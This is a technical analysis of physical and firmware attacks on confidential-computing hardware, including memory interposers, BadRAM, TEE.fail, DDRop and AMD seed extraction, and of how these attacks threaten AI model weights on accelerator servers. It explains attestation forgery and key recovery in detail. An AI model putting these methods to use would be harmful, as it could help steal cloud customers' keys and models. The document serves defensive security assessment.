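*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019) describes Membuster, an attack that worked against early SGX, whose encryption included a counter so that the same data produced a different ciphertext each time the processor wrote it. But the processor still sent the memory module an unencrypted address for every read and write. Lee and colleagues recorded these addresses and inferred the data from them. For example, a spelling checker looks up each word of a document in a stored word list. Different words lead to different places in the list, so the order in which the program visits those places reveals much of the text.

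The main difficulty was that most lookups never reach the memory wires, because the processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. It goes out to the memory modules only when the data is not in the cache. An attacker has to force more of these lookups without slowing the program enough for its owner to notice, so Membuster needed control of the operating system as well as a tap on the wires.

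In a conference poster titled *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) cite this earlier work's price of $170,000 for a memory tap and call such figures "vastly overestimated". This is a fair warning to anyone who relied on the price to keep attackers away, but the cheaper equipment also does less. The WireTap and TEE.fail teams used outdated second-hand analysers, and had to slow the server's memory down until the analysers could keep up. Slower memory doesn't matter on a server that the attacker owns, but a sudden slowdown in a working data centre is more likely to attract attention.

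### Two addresses for the same memory

BadRAM works without a tap by changing the contents of a memory module's configuration chip, which reports the module's size when the server starts. The module then appears larger than it is, so the processor uses addresses for memory that does not exist. The module directs these false addresses to cells that already have another address. AMD's access rules stop the hypervisor from using a protected virtual machine's normal addresses, but the hypervisor can reach the same cells through the false addresses.

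An attacker who reads the server's memory finds only ciphertext, because the encryption still works. But the attacker can copy the ciphertext and put it back later, and AMD's SEV-SNP cannot detect this because it does not guarantee that the data in memory is the most recent version. ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* quotes the researchers as saying that they could fake attestation reports and insert backdoors into any virtual machine protected by SEV, the family of memory encryption features that includes SEV-SNP.

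*BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025) describes an attack that costs about $10 and requires access to the memory module only once. No extra device has to stay in the server afterwards. Intel's processors were better protected because SGX and TDX already checked for duplicate addresses at startup and marked the memory lines that belonged to them. AMD has since added its own startup check.

Software can rewrite some configuration chips, so an attacker may not need even the single visit. In 2026 researchers used this weakness against Windows computers, as described in University of Birmingham's *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access*. The memory maker Corsair responded with a tool that lets owners write-protect their modules. A server's owner should therefore check for write protection as well as updated firmware, although the Windows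 attack does not show that a remote intruder could repeat BadRAM on a cloud server.

Battering RAM gets past a startup check because its interposer passes signals through unchanged while the server starts. Then, "with just a flip of a switch", the interposer begins to redirect protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, according to the researchers in The Hacker News (2025). KU Leuven, where several of the researchers work, says the device costs less than 50 euros.

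Intel's mark on protected memory separates enclaves from ordinary software, but it did not stop Battering RAM. The mark cannot detect one enclave interfering with another, because both write lines with the same mark. Johnson and colleagues relied on the startup check to catch such interference, but Battering RAM creates its duplicate addresses after that check.

The attack also went further on Intel than on AMD because Intel's SGX encrypts all enclaves with a single key. As a commenter on the forum Hacker News explains, an attacker can start an enclave, have the processor encrypt data of their choice, and use the interposer to place the result in another enclave's memory. If the addresses match, the victim decrypts it correctly. Moving the victim's encrypted data into the attacker's enclave lets the attacker read it. Intel confirms that the researchers gained arbitrary read and write access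 to SGX memory.

AMD gives each virtual machine (VM) its own encryption key, so data moved from one VM to another would decrypt to noise. An attacker can still restore a VM's own old data. According to The Hacker News, this got past AMD's fix for BadRAM and allowed a backdoor to be planted again.

### Why repeated ciphertexts reveal a secret

WireTap and TEE.fail change nothing in memory. They exploit the *deterministic* encryption of current server TEEs, in which the ciphertext depends on only three things:

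ciphertext = Encrypt(key, address, data)

Sakurai identifies this as a major root cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Including the address means that the same data look different in different places, so an attacker can't find repeated contents by comparing one part of memory with another. It does not hide a repeat at the same address. Early SGX did so by adding the counter to the input:

ciphertext = Encrypt(key, address, counter, data)

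Intel dropped the counter along with the integrity tree.

A simplified example shows how much a repeat can reveal. To sign a message, a common method multiplies a fixed public point on a curve by a secret number. To save time, the program handles the secret four bits at a time. Four bits have 16 possible values, from 0 to 15, so the program first computes a table of 16 results, one for each value. At each step it looks up the result for the next four bits and copies it into a working slot, which is always at the same address. An observer on the memory wires might see this:

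| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four secret bits, as a number | 3 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Start of the ciphertext in the working slot | 9F | 41 | 9F | C2 | 08 | 9F |

The observer cannot decrypt 9F but can tell that steps 1, 3 and 6 used the same table entry. To identify that entry, the observer needs a dictionary of all 16 ciphertexts. Suppose the program fills the table in a known order, from 0 to 15, and computes each entry in the same working slot. The first ciphertext then stands for 0, the second for 1, and so on, which lets the observer translate the later sequence. A 256-bit secret takes 64 steps, so 64 matches reveal all of it without breaking the encryption.

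Even without a dictionary, an attacker can use the repeated ciphertexts to narrow the search from 2^256 possible secrets, which is too many to test, to about 21 trillion candidates. That is the number of ways to assign 16 values to 16 ciphertexts, and it is feasible to test them all against the public result of the calculation.

Losing this one number is enough to lose the signing key. In ECDSA, the signature method that Intel's attestation uses, the signer picks a new secret number k for each signature. The two published parts of the signature, r and s, are related to k, the private key d and a fingerprint h of the message by

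s = (h + r × d) / k

where the arithmetic is modulo a large known number. Everything except k and d is public. Anyone who learns k from a single signature can rearrange the equation and calculate the private key:

d = (s × k − h) / r

Cryptographic programmers write "constant-time" code to keep memory use from leaking secrets. Such code takes the same steps and touches the same addresses whatever the secret is. In the example, it would read all 16 table entries at every step and keep only the one it needs. This defeats an observer who sees only addresses, as Membuster did, but the chosen entry still produces a recognisable ciphertext when the program stores it. Wilke (2025), a doctoral thesis by one of the BadRAM researchers, examines how watching deterministic ciphertexts for changes leaks the underlying data.

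The leak is much more useful against keys than against model weights. Memory encryption works on 16-byte blocks, each of which can hold eight 16-bit weights. A block has 2^128 possible values, and most blocks of weights will never recur at the same address, so an observer cannot build a useful dictionary of them. A thief would do better to steal a key that protects the weights elsewhere or makes an unprotected machine look genuine.

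Programmers can also protect secrets by mixing a new random number into each secret value before storing it, so that no ciphertext repeats. They would have to do this everywhere a secret might reach memory, and The Hacker News reports that software countermeasures of this kind are likely to be expensive. Changing the encryption itself would be more reliable, but Chuang and colleagues write that Intel told them a microcode update cannot change the encryption circuit in existing chips.

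### From WireTap to TEE.fail

WireTap applied this method to SGX servers with DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built the interposer from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000 and used it to extract an SGX attestation key. *WireTap Attack Steals Intel SGX Attestation Keys via DDR4 Interposer*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that the extraction took about 45 minutes and that the attack did not modify system software. The claim about system software is hard to reconcile with SecurityWeek's description of an attacker controlling the enclave, and the same universities' later attack on DDR5 required changes to the operating system.

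The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that WireTap mainly breaks secrecy, while Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity. Intel's memory encryption was vulnerable to both because it produced the same ciphertext whenever the same data was written to the same address, and it could not reliably detect old or misplaced data.

TEE.fail extended the passive attack to DDR5, so moving to newer memory is not enough to prevent it. According to Intel, TEE.fail affects fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6, whereas WireTap and Battering RAM affected only the third generation.

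TEE.fail depended on controlling the operating system. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for SGX or TDX, and each DDR5 module has two channels. The interposer could record only one of these 16 channels, so Chuang and colleagues worked out how the processor spreads addresses across modules and changed the kernel to send the data they wanted to that channel. They also had to force data out of the processor's cache and control the enclave's progress so that each recording matched a known step of the calculation. A technician who fitted the same interposer but could not run software on the host would have recorded a lot of ciphertext with little idea of what it meant.

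With that control, Chuang and colleagues needed only one signing operation to obtain the key. SGX and TDX attestation depend on an Intel-supplied enclave that holds a certified key for the machine. They extracted this key from a fully updated machine that Intel's checks rated as trustworthy. They could then sign SGX or TDX reports for software running without a TEE on any computer.

Moving Intel's key into a shielded block on the processor would stop that theft but leave other secrets exposed. The team demonstrated this by also attacking the Secret blockchain network without the stolen Intel key. They read a private key from one machine's application enclave and used it to obtain the network's master key. The same approach could work against a customer's own keys if the customer's software stores values derived from them in ordinary server memory.

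AMD's newer Ciphertext Hiding defence prevents the hypervisor from reading a protected machine's ciphertext. AMD introduced it in response to earlier attacks that watched ciphertexts from software, and it does not protect against a device on the memory wires. Despite this defence, the researchers extracted signing keys from a constant-time program in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. This is serious for the owner of those keys, but narrower than the Intel result because the researchers did not obtain AMD's own attestation key.

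That key has also turned out to be vulnerable to a software attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports using software alone to extract the secret seed from which AMD's "Milan" server processors derive their attestation keys, so an attacker with one of these older machines may not need even a cheap interposer. The paper also rates attacks on memory as generally less demanding than fault injection.

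### How DDRop makes a write disappear

DDR5 reorganised the signals that carry addresses and commands, which made Battering RAM's redirection impractical. TEE.fail could read DDR5 memory but not change it. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first interposer attack to alter what a DDR5 server reads from its memory and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

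DDRop exploits the error checking in DDR5 memory to make it drop writes. Each command to a DDR5 module carries a parity bit, which lets the module detect a command that was damaged on the way. If the check fails, the module discards the command and sends an alert to the processor. DDRop makes the check fail when the processor sends a write, then blocks the alert, so the processor carries on as if the new data were in place.

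When the processor later reads that address, it gets the previous contents, which still decrypt because the key and address have not changed and nothing in the ciphertext records when the processor wrote it. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare this to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If someone prevents the owner from adding a line, the notebook still opens with the right key and the remaining text makes sense.

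On TDX, dropping a write gives the attacker access to any part of the server's memory. Every virtual machine has page tables, which translate the addresses it uses into physical locations. If a hypervisor could edit those tables, it could point one virtual machine at another's memory. Intel therefore encrypts the tables under the virtual machine's key and lets only the TDX module, which is trusted firmware, change them.

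The TDX module fills each new page of a table with blank entries before using it. DDRop drops those writes, so the page keeps old ciphertext that the attacker prepared, which decrypts to entries the attacker chose. A virtual machine the attacker controls can then reach any physical address. De Meulemeester and colleagues describe this step as completely deterministic, so it does not depend on repeated trials.

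*Switching on debug mode.* TDX has a debug flag that lets the hypervisor read a virtual machine's memory during development. It is off in production. The victim's flag is encrypted under a key the attacker doesn't have, so they can't set it directly. They can overwrite it with ciphertext made under their own key, which decrypts to random noise under the victim's key, so each attempt has a 50% chance of turning the flag on. If the attempts are independent, the chance of success after five is about 97%. The hypervisor then uses the normal debug command to copy the victim's memory in plaintext, and restores the original ciphertext. The victim keeps running, and its attestation status does not change.

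An attacker can forge the measurement of their own virtual machine to hide a backdoor in it. When the virtual machine starts, the TDX module records a fingerprint of its initial software, called the launch measurement. This record is encrypted with the virtual machine's own key, so data written from that machine decrypts to meaningful values instead of noise. The attacker replaces the fingerprint with that of a trusted program. When a customer asks for attestation, the TDX module produces a valid report containing the false fingerprint.

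DDRop makes a genuine server sign a false statement about its own software, whereas the attacker in TEE.fail signs a false report with a stolen key. A relying party that uses an allow-list or ownership certificates would accept DDRop's false statement if the server was approved. These schemes therefore protect against DDRop only if the building's security and the server's history rule out physical tampering.

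On AMD's SEV-SNP, the published effect is more limited. DDRop can make a protected virtual machine keep using old memory contents that the attacker selected. The attack uses the hypervisor's interfaces for moving protected memory, so it doesn't require a bug in the customer's software. The damage depends on what the old data were. For example, a virtual machine might keep applying a permission that its owner had just withdrawn. De Meulemeester and colleagues claim that DDRop can forge attestation on TDX, but they do not claim this for AMD. Their earlier BadRAM attack faked attestation on AMD.

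### What Intel's integrity modes stop

TDX can protect memory integrity in two ways. *Logical integrity*, the default, uses the ownership mark described above, which does not show which virtual machine wrote a line or whether its contents are correct. *Cryptographic integrity* also stores a short check value calculated from the data with a secret key. This value is 28 bits long, according to the Battering RAM paper as quoted in a Hacker News discussion of the attack. A line of random noise would therefore have about a one in 268 million chance of passing the check, compared with one in two for DDRop's attempt to flip the debug flag.

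| Attack | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Host software tampers with protected memory | Detected | Detected |
| Interposer matches repeated ciphertexts, as in TEE.fail | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Interposer creates duplicate addresses, as in Battering RAM | Not stopped | Additional protection, according to Intel |
| DDRop corrupts another virtual machine to turn on debug mode | Works | Stopped by the check across different keys |
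| DDRop forges the measurement of the attacker's own machine | Works | Works |

The weakness in the last row is the hardest to fix. Cryptographic integrity detects data written under the wrong key, but every write in the forged-measurement attack uses the right one. The stale page-table entries also pass, because this mode does not detect old data. The processor could reject them only if it also checked freshness.

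Cryptographic integrity is still worth having because it stops a DDRop attacker from using the published method to read another customer's virtual machine. That kind of access is the more direct threat to weights and prompts in host memory. The attacker would instead have to persuade the customer to send new secrets to a backdoored machine.

Intel recommends cryptographic integrity as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but offers it on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. Battering RAM attacked third-generation machines, whose owners would have to buy new servers to follow the advice. The mode is also optional, and the attacker in DDRop controls the BIOS, the startup firmware through which an owner normally changes such settings. A tenant who depends on this protection should therefore ask for signed evidence that it is on.

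### What the low prices leave out

De Meulemeester and colleagues' figure of $159 is the price of parts for one DDRop interposer in a batch of ten. It excludes research, development and assembly. Nine researchers from Google, two universities in continental Europe and one in Britain did the original work, which would have cost more than $159 a day. An attacker also needs a suitable server to practise on, which costs far more than the interposer.

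Most of the research, however, only has to be done once. DDRop's circuit designs, firmware and attack code are public, so someone copying the attack can skip the hardest part. They still need enough skill in electronics to assemble and test the board, and enough knowledge of Intel's or AMD's software to adapt the code to another server. Those skills are common in universities and hardware companies, and a criminal group could hire someone who has them, so it would be unsafe to assume that only a state could carry out the attack.

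Reported times vary because they cover different parts of an attack. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) includes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, compared with the 45 minutes reported for WireTap. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that DDRop takes minutes to install and that the attacker then does everything through software. These figures exclude months of development and the time needed to make an attack work reliably on an unfamiliar machine. For a guard or an escort, the minutes beside the server matter most, because the attacker can prepare elsewhere.

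Needing full control of the host's software is a much greater obstacle for some attackers than for others. A cloud company already has that control, as does anyone who buys a server to extract its attestation key, so the published attacks are cheap for them. The low price of an interposer is therefore stronger evidence of danger from a dishonest operator than from a stranger who gets into the hall.

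### What would settle the question

The attacks have shown that memory interposition can be cheap on a server the attacker owns and controls. It is still uncertain how hard it is on a working AI server in someone else's rack, but a few experiments would reduce that uncertainty.

The most useful test would be for an independent team to reproduce DDRop from the published files. The team should record how long the work took, what skills it required and how many boards or servers it ruined. The claim that the attack needs specialists would be hard to defend if two competent graduate students succeeded within a few weeks. If several capable teams failed, the price of the parts would be a poor guide to how hard the attack is.

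A second test should use a fully loaded eight-accelerator server, with its usual cooling and all its memory modules in place, and keep the interposer running for weeks. A laboratory attack has to work only once, but a spy might have to wait for a particular model to pass through the host. Frequent memory errors or crashes during that time would make the attack considerably harder. The testers should also try both of Intel's integrity modes, and find out whether a remote customer can tell which one is on.

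For AMD, the main uncertainty is whether someone can use DDRop's stale data to get plaintext secrets or forge attestation on a fully updated machine. A public demonstration would show that AMD's exposure is close to Intel's. A failed attempt by one team would be weaker evidence in the other direction, since Battering RAM succeeded within a year of the fixes for BadRAM.

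## What a broken host means for the accelerator and for other customers

The published interposers attack the host's memory, not the accelerator. NVIDIA's chips have their own identity key, startup checks and memory, but they can't protect a model on their own once the host has failed. They depend on a confidential virtual machine on the host, which sets up the accelerator, shares its encryption keys and checks its attestation. An attacker who steals a key from one server can also deceive customers who have never used that server.

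### Where the accelerator relies on the host

Gu and colleagues traced how an H100 enters confidential mode. In the table, the host includes the confidential virtual machine, which runs on the host's processor and keeps its data in the host's memory.

| Step | What happens | What depends on the host |
|---|---|---|
| Identity key | NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into fuses that only a security processor inside the accelerator can read | Nothing |
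| Secure boot | Small processors in the accelerator start in turn and run only firmware with a valid NVIDIA signature | The driver supplies some of the firmware but can't alter it without invalidating the signature |
| Session keys | The driver and the accelerator agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it | The virtual machine has a copy of every key |
| Encrypted transfers | Each side encrypts what it sends and checks what it receives | The virtual machine encrypts the weights and prompts |
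| Signed report | The accelerator signs fingerprints of its firmware and settings | A program in the virtual machine usually fetches and checks the report |
| Release for work | The accelerator starts to accept jobs | The virtual machine gives the instruction |

The accelerator's identity key and secure boot are well protected against a broken host. The key that signs reports is also hard to steal, because the accelerator derives it internally from the fused secret and the firmware's fingerprint.

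The session keys are much more exposed. An attacker who uses DDRop to switch on debug mode can copy the virtual machine's memory in plaintext, including these keys, and then decrypt the traffic to the accelerator. Decrypting the traffic may be unnecessary for stealing weights and prompts, because they pass through the same memory. But the keys might also let the attacker send commands that the accelerator would accept as its owner's, such as a command to copy data out of its HBM. Nobody seems to have demonstrated this, but it follows from the design. Gu and colleagues likewise conclude that a compromised virtual machine undermines the accelerator's protection.

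A passive interposer like the one in TEE.fail would have more difficulty recovering a session key, because the key is random and the attacker can't build a dictionary that includes its ciphertext. The calculation that produces the shared secret is a more promising target, if it handles its secret in small pieces as Intel's signing code did.

The driver is another weak point. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the security company CENSUS, describes tests of an H100 with an Intel host on Google Cloud. The accelerator's report covers its firmware but not the driver that loads the firmware and negotiates the keys. A malicious driver could therefore tamper with the key agreement while the accelerator still produced valid reports. The customer has to check the driver through the processor's attestation, which can cover the software in the virtual machine. But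 Google does not publish the source code of the firmware that starts the virtual machine and, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, builds it with proprietary tools, so outsiders can't rebuild it and compare the result.

### What encrypting the PCIe link has changed

Before NVIDIA introduced confidential computing, weights crossed the PCIe link unencrypted. In *Hermes Attack* (2020), Zhu, Cheng and colleagues rebuilt entire neural networks from a recording of this traffic. They had to work out NVIDIA's undocumented command formats, pick out the relevant packets and put them back in order. On three NVIDIA GPU platforms, the stolen models were as accurate as the originals.

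Encryption blocks this route for anyone without the session keys. Gu and colleagues found bookkeeping data in plaintext, including the length of each command, which can reveal its type.

The exposed signals for wiping memory are more worrying. The driver signs its wipe commands, so an attacker can't alter them. But the accelerator's reply confirming that the wipe is finished is unprotected, because the security processor that sends it can decrypt data but not encrypt it. An attacker might fake this reply and make the driver treat memory as clean too early. Gu and colleagues did not try this attack, and old data would survive only if the attacker also stopped or delayed the wipe command.

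The experiments used one H100 at a time with drivers that NVIDIA has since replaced. But the release notes for a later driver, version 590, indicate that Hopper and Blackwell still used the same encrypted transfer method, so similar gaps may remain.

Encryption can also reduce speed more than the best results suggest. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured losses of 13 to 27% on most of their language-model tests on a B300, compared with the 1 to 3% that Asad and Grunseid measured on a well-configured B200. Much of the loss came from many small transfers, each with a fixed delay. In one test, changing one scheduling setting recovered 57% of the loss.

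An operator who doesn't make such changes has a reason to leave confidential mode off. Leaving it off would expose the weights to a Hermes-style attack again. The accelerator's report shows whether the mode is on, but customers also need to know that the report came from the accelerator they are using.

### A genuine report from another computer

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues exploited this gap by signing a false report with an Intel key they had extracted and pairing it with a genuine report from an NVIDIA chip in a different computer.

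They tried this on two applications built with dstack, Phala's toolkit for running software in confidential virtual machines. One hosted programming notebooks, and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation check while their work ran without any TEE protection.

Chuang and colleagues didn't need to steal the accelerator's identity key, because the signature on the borrowed report was valid. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, an Ars Technica article from October 2025, NVIDIA did not bind its reports to the virtual machine an accelerator serves. Requiring a fresh random number in each report doesn't help, because the attacker can relay the number.

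It is unclear whether NVIDIA has since bound its reports to machines, and it appears not to have published a notice about TEE.fail. Some operators have built their own links between the two attestations. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that puts the accelerator's report inside the Intel report, so one signature covers both. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads on clusters of servers, also checks both attestations together. CENSUS had to link them by hand because Intel's service for checking both at once did not work on Google Cloud at the time.

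These links work only if the processor's signature is trustworthy. In a genuine virtual machine, the approved software puts the report of the accelerator it is using into the combined report. But someone with a stolen Intel key can forge the combined report and insert a report from another accelerator. Combining the reports therefore helps against a dishonest operator who lacks the key, but not against one who has used TEE.fail to steal it.

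Binding by NVIDIA would help more, because the attacker would need a suitable accelerator in the server instead of just a report from one. That would make the attack more expensive but would not prevent it either. An attacker could still attach a genuine accelerator to an unprotected virtual machine, forge the Intel report for that machine and read the session keys from its memory. The accelerator's report would be entirely accurate, but the attacker could read everything the customer sent.

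### Why one key can deceive so many customers

Intel certifies a separate key for each server, but relying parties often accept any of these keys. A forged report passes their checks because it is signed with a key from a genuine, fully updated machine and contains fingerprints the attacker chose. The customer it deceives may be on another continent and use a different cloud company.

The attacker still has to get customers to connect to the false machine. This is easy on a network that sends work to anyone with a valid report. Chuang and colleagues showed, for instance, that a dishonest operator could extract configuration secrets from BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks for Ethereum, and secretly trade ahead of its users. A company that rents servers directly from one cloud provider is much harder to deceive, especially if it uses an allow-list or a location proof like that of Rezabek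 and colleagues.

When a key is stolen, the manufacturer usually revokes its certificate, and relying parties check for revocation before they trust a signature. NVIDIA runs an online service for these checks, and Intel publishes lists of revoked certificates for its processors. NVIDIA's checking program looks up the certificates in the accelerator's chain and requests the accelerator's report only if they pass. These queries travel over the host's network connection, so the program has to treat a missing reply as a failure. Otherwise the host could hide a revocation by blocking the reply.

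A manufacturer can revoke a stolen key only once it knows which key was stolen. TEE.fail leaves the server working and its certificate valid, so Intel may never find out. Revocation also does little against borrowed attestation reports, because if NVIDIA revoked the accelerator that supplied one, the attacker could rent another.

Manufacturers can also issue a security update that gives each updated machine a new key, and relying parties then stop accepting the old version. This works well when the update fixes the flaw that exposed the key. It does little against an interposer, because an attacker who owns the server can install the update and extract the new key the same way. Intel could revoke every server that is vulnerable to TEE.fail, but that would shut out the honest owners of nearly all its current TEE servers.

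Customers also depend on how well Intel protects its own systems. CENSUS reports that Intel's certification service can derive the private key of any server it certifies. A breach of that service could therefore expose far more keys than a thief could extract with interposers.

### Extracting AMD's seed without a visit

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, by Shen and Qin, describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC "Milan" processors. The attacker must control the host and be able to rewrite its startup firmware, which is often possible remotely through the baseboard management controller.

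AMD designed the derivation of signing keys from the chip's root seed so that a flaw in old firmware would not endanger newer versions. In simplified form, for version numbers up to 255:

seed for version v = root seed, hashed 255 − v times

A hash is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Someone who steals the seed for version 10 can hash it to get the seed for version 9, but can't work backwards to the seed for version 11. Anyone who obtains the root seed can calculate the seeds for all versions.

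Shen and Qin first ran their own code on the chip's security processor by exploiting a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. They then found that AMD had protected the seed's fuses against reading but not against writing. A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but never back, so writing a 1 changes nothing if the fuse already holds a 1. They could work out the original seed one bit at a time by checking whether each write altered the chip's signing key. An attacker who has the seed can forge valid reports for any firmware version, including future ones.

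AMD replied in April 2026 that it did not believe any action was necessary, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. This is a weak reason, since AMD can't change the flawed code after manufacture and introduced versioned keys to keep old flaws from undermining attestation. Another firmware update would not help, because the thief could calculate the new version's key too. Relying parties can protect themselves by refusing Milan processors, or by accepting only specific machines whose operators they trust. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so their work does not show that newer AMD processors have the same weakness.

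For a cloud customer, the Milan attack is in one respect more worrying than TEE.fail, because a rogue administrator could carry it out without entering the building. Guards and cameras can make it harder to fit the interposer that TEE.fail needs, but they would not stop that administrator. AMD's cloud-specific signing keys may also be at risk, because the chip's own key protects them on their way to the server.

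### Customers who share a server

A broken host also threatens the other customers on the same machine. NVIDIA's software allows several confidential virtual machines on one server, and an attacker could use DDRop against each of them in turn.

On NVIDIA's B300 servers, tenants can also share the fabric that connects the eight accelerators, which consists of two switch chips. The Fabric Manager, a program on the host, divides the accelerators into groups of one, two, four or eight and assigns the groups to tenants. In Hopper's eight-accelerator mode, a single tenant received all eight accelerators.

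Yin and Wang, who work for Phala, ran two tenants at the same time on a B300 and gave each two accelerators. Each tenant could see only its own accelerators. A tenant could check its virtual machine's attestation, its accelerators' reports and the apparent health of the fabric, but not which Fabric Manager was running, how the operator had configured it, or where the switches' routing tables could send its data.

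A dishonest operator might therefore change the routing without changing the tenant's attestations. NVLink encryption should keep misdirected data unreadable, so disruption is more likely than theft of weights. Yin and Wang tested the separation in normal use but did not attack it. They suggest signing the routing tables and running the Fabric Manager in a virtual machine that tenants can verify. Until operators do this, a tenant who needs only one accelerator can avoid the problem by not using the fabric.

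NVIDIA's Vera Rubin generation could remove some of these dependencies, because NVIDIA designs its host processor, Vera, itself. An attacker could not use a stolen Intel or AMD key to deceive a customer who accepted only Vera hosts. But the accelerators would still depend on a host, and outside researchers have had little time to test how well Vera protects its memory and keys. It is also unclear whether customers will be able to verify the fabric's routing.

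### Experiments that would narrow the answer

The most direct experiment would be to use DDRop on a host with a confidential accelerator attached, then try to read the accelerator's HBM with the stolen session keys. Success would confirm that the accelerator's memory is only as safe as the host's. The attempt might instead fail, for example because the attacker's messages put the two sides' message counts out of step and ended the session. The accelerator would then have some protection of its own, at least for weights no longer in host memory.

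Researchers should also repeat the borrowed-report attack with NVIDIA's current software, using both a forged Intel report and a genuine one. If the false pairing still works with the forged report, a stolen processor key is enough to defeat the accelerator's attestation as well.

On a B300, a team that controls the host could change the routes between two consenting tenants while they exchange known data. The result would be reassuring if neither tenant received readable data from the other and both could detect the change. If either tenant did receive readable data, operators would have to stop sharing the fabric between customers.

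Revocation needs to be tested in practice. A team that extracts a key could tell the manufacturer and measure how long relying parties keep accepting attestation reports signed with that key. If most rejected them within days, the main remaining problem would be detecting thefts. If many still accepted them months later, customers would need allow-lists even for thefts that the manufacturer knows about.

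## Whether the accelerator package protects what is inside it

While a model runs, NVIDIA relies mainly on the accelerator's package to protect the weights from someone with physical access. If the package is a strong barrier, operators can concentrate on protecting the host and its keys; otherwise, someone could steal a model from the accelerator even after Intel and AMD had fixed every flaw in host memory.

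### Reading the memory inside the package

According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are in plaintext even in confidential mode because the overhead of encrypting HBM is prohibitive. The accelerator reads the weights every time it computes another piece of text, and encryption would add work to each read. The overhead may be prohibitive for HBM, but NVIDIA does encrypt the slower memory of its RTX PRO 6000.

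A copy of this memory would be easy to use. Common software for running models stores the weights in large, continuous blocks, roughly in the order the model needs them, so a thief could work out from the raw data where each layer begins. CloakLM makes this harder by shuffling the layers and scattering their pages around the HBM. Its threat model excludes attackers who can read the page tables, which record where each page went. But *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's GPUs keep those tables in GPU memory, so someone who copied all of the HBM would probably get the tables too.

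The best argument that the package protects its contents is that its wires are very hard to reach. A DDR5 interposer fits into a socket whose contacts are a little under a millimetre apart, but an H100 has no such socket. Its HBM stacks and processor die sit side by side on a slab of silicon, and 1,024 data wires run a few millimetres through the slab from each stack to the die. The wires end in solder bumps about 55 micrometres apart. An attacker would have to lift a stack or cut into the silicon, attach probes without breaking the neighbouring wires, and keep the chip cool enough to run. A mistake would probably destroy an accelerator worth tens of thousands of dollars, and the weights in its memory would be lost when the power went off.

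Tapping one wire would also achieve little, because the H100 spreads the weights across five active stacks with 5,120 data wires in total. TEE.fail needed only one memory channel because its target was a single small key. To steal a whole model, a thief would need thousands of probes, or enough control of the software to send the weights over a few wires a little at a time. Someone with that much control may have easier ways to copy the model.

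This argument relies on the attack being difficult, and it is unclear whether anyone has published a successful attempt to read HBM in a data-centre accelerator. Jain and colleagues write that hardware probing can recover plaintext weights from HBM, but the physical attack they cite, Hermes, recorded traffic on the PCIe link outside the package. Laboratories that investigate failed chips already open packages and probe individual wires. The package is therefore likely to stop a bribed technician during a short repair, but much less certain to stop a state that can buy many accelerators to practise on.

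An attacker can avoid the wires by probing the die from the back. Accelerator dies are mounted upside down, with their circuits facing the board, and silicon is transparent to infrared light. An attacker can therefore shine an infrared laser through the back at a transistor and measure the reflection, which changes slightly as the transistor switches. *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing* (Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues, 2017) describes using this method to read decrypted data inside a programmable chip. The optical analysis took less than ten working days. That chip's transistors were much larger than those in current accelerators, where a laser spot would cover many transistors at once. The attacker would also have to remove the cooling from the back of the die and still keep the chip running. The method reads only a few points at a time, so it is a more plausible threat to an identity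 key than to billions of weights.

### Listening to a chip at work

An attacker may be able to learn something without opening the package, by measuring side channels such as power use and electromagnetic emissions. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) recovered a network's structure with a $3 magnetic sensor beside a GPU's power cable. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) recovered weights from NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers for devices such as cameras and drones. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) made that attack faster and tried a version of it on a desktop graphics card from a distance. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, October 2026) targeted a language model's words instead of its weights.

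| Attack | Device | Position of the sensor | Recordings | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic sensor | Several GPUs | Millimetres from the power cable | One query | Type, order and size of the layers |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano and Orin Nano | On the opened device | Millions | Weights of image-recognition networks |
| Kraken, close up | Jetson Orin Nano | At the surface of the bare chip | About 100,000 to 300,000 | All 288 weights of one layer |
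| Kraken, at a distance | RTX 4090 | 100 cm away, behind glass | 2 million | One weight exactly; two others narrowed down |
| Edge language model | Raspberry Pi 5, using its ordinary processor | Under the circuit board, at the processor | 120,750, most of them to train the attack | Generated words and the gist of prompts |

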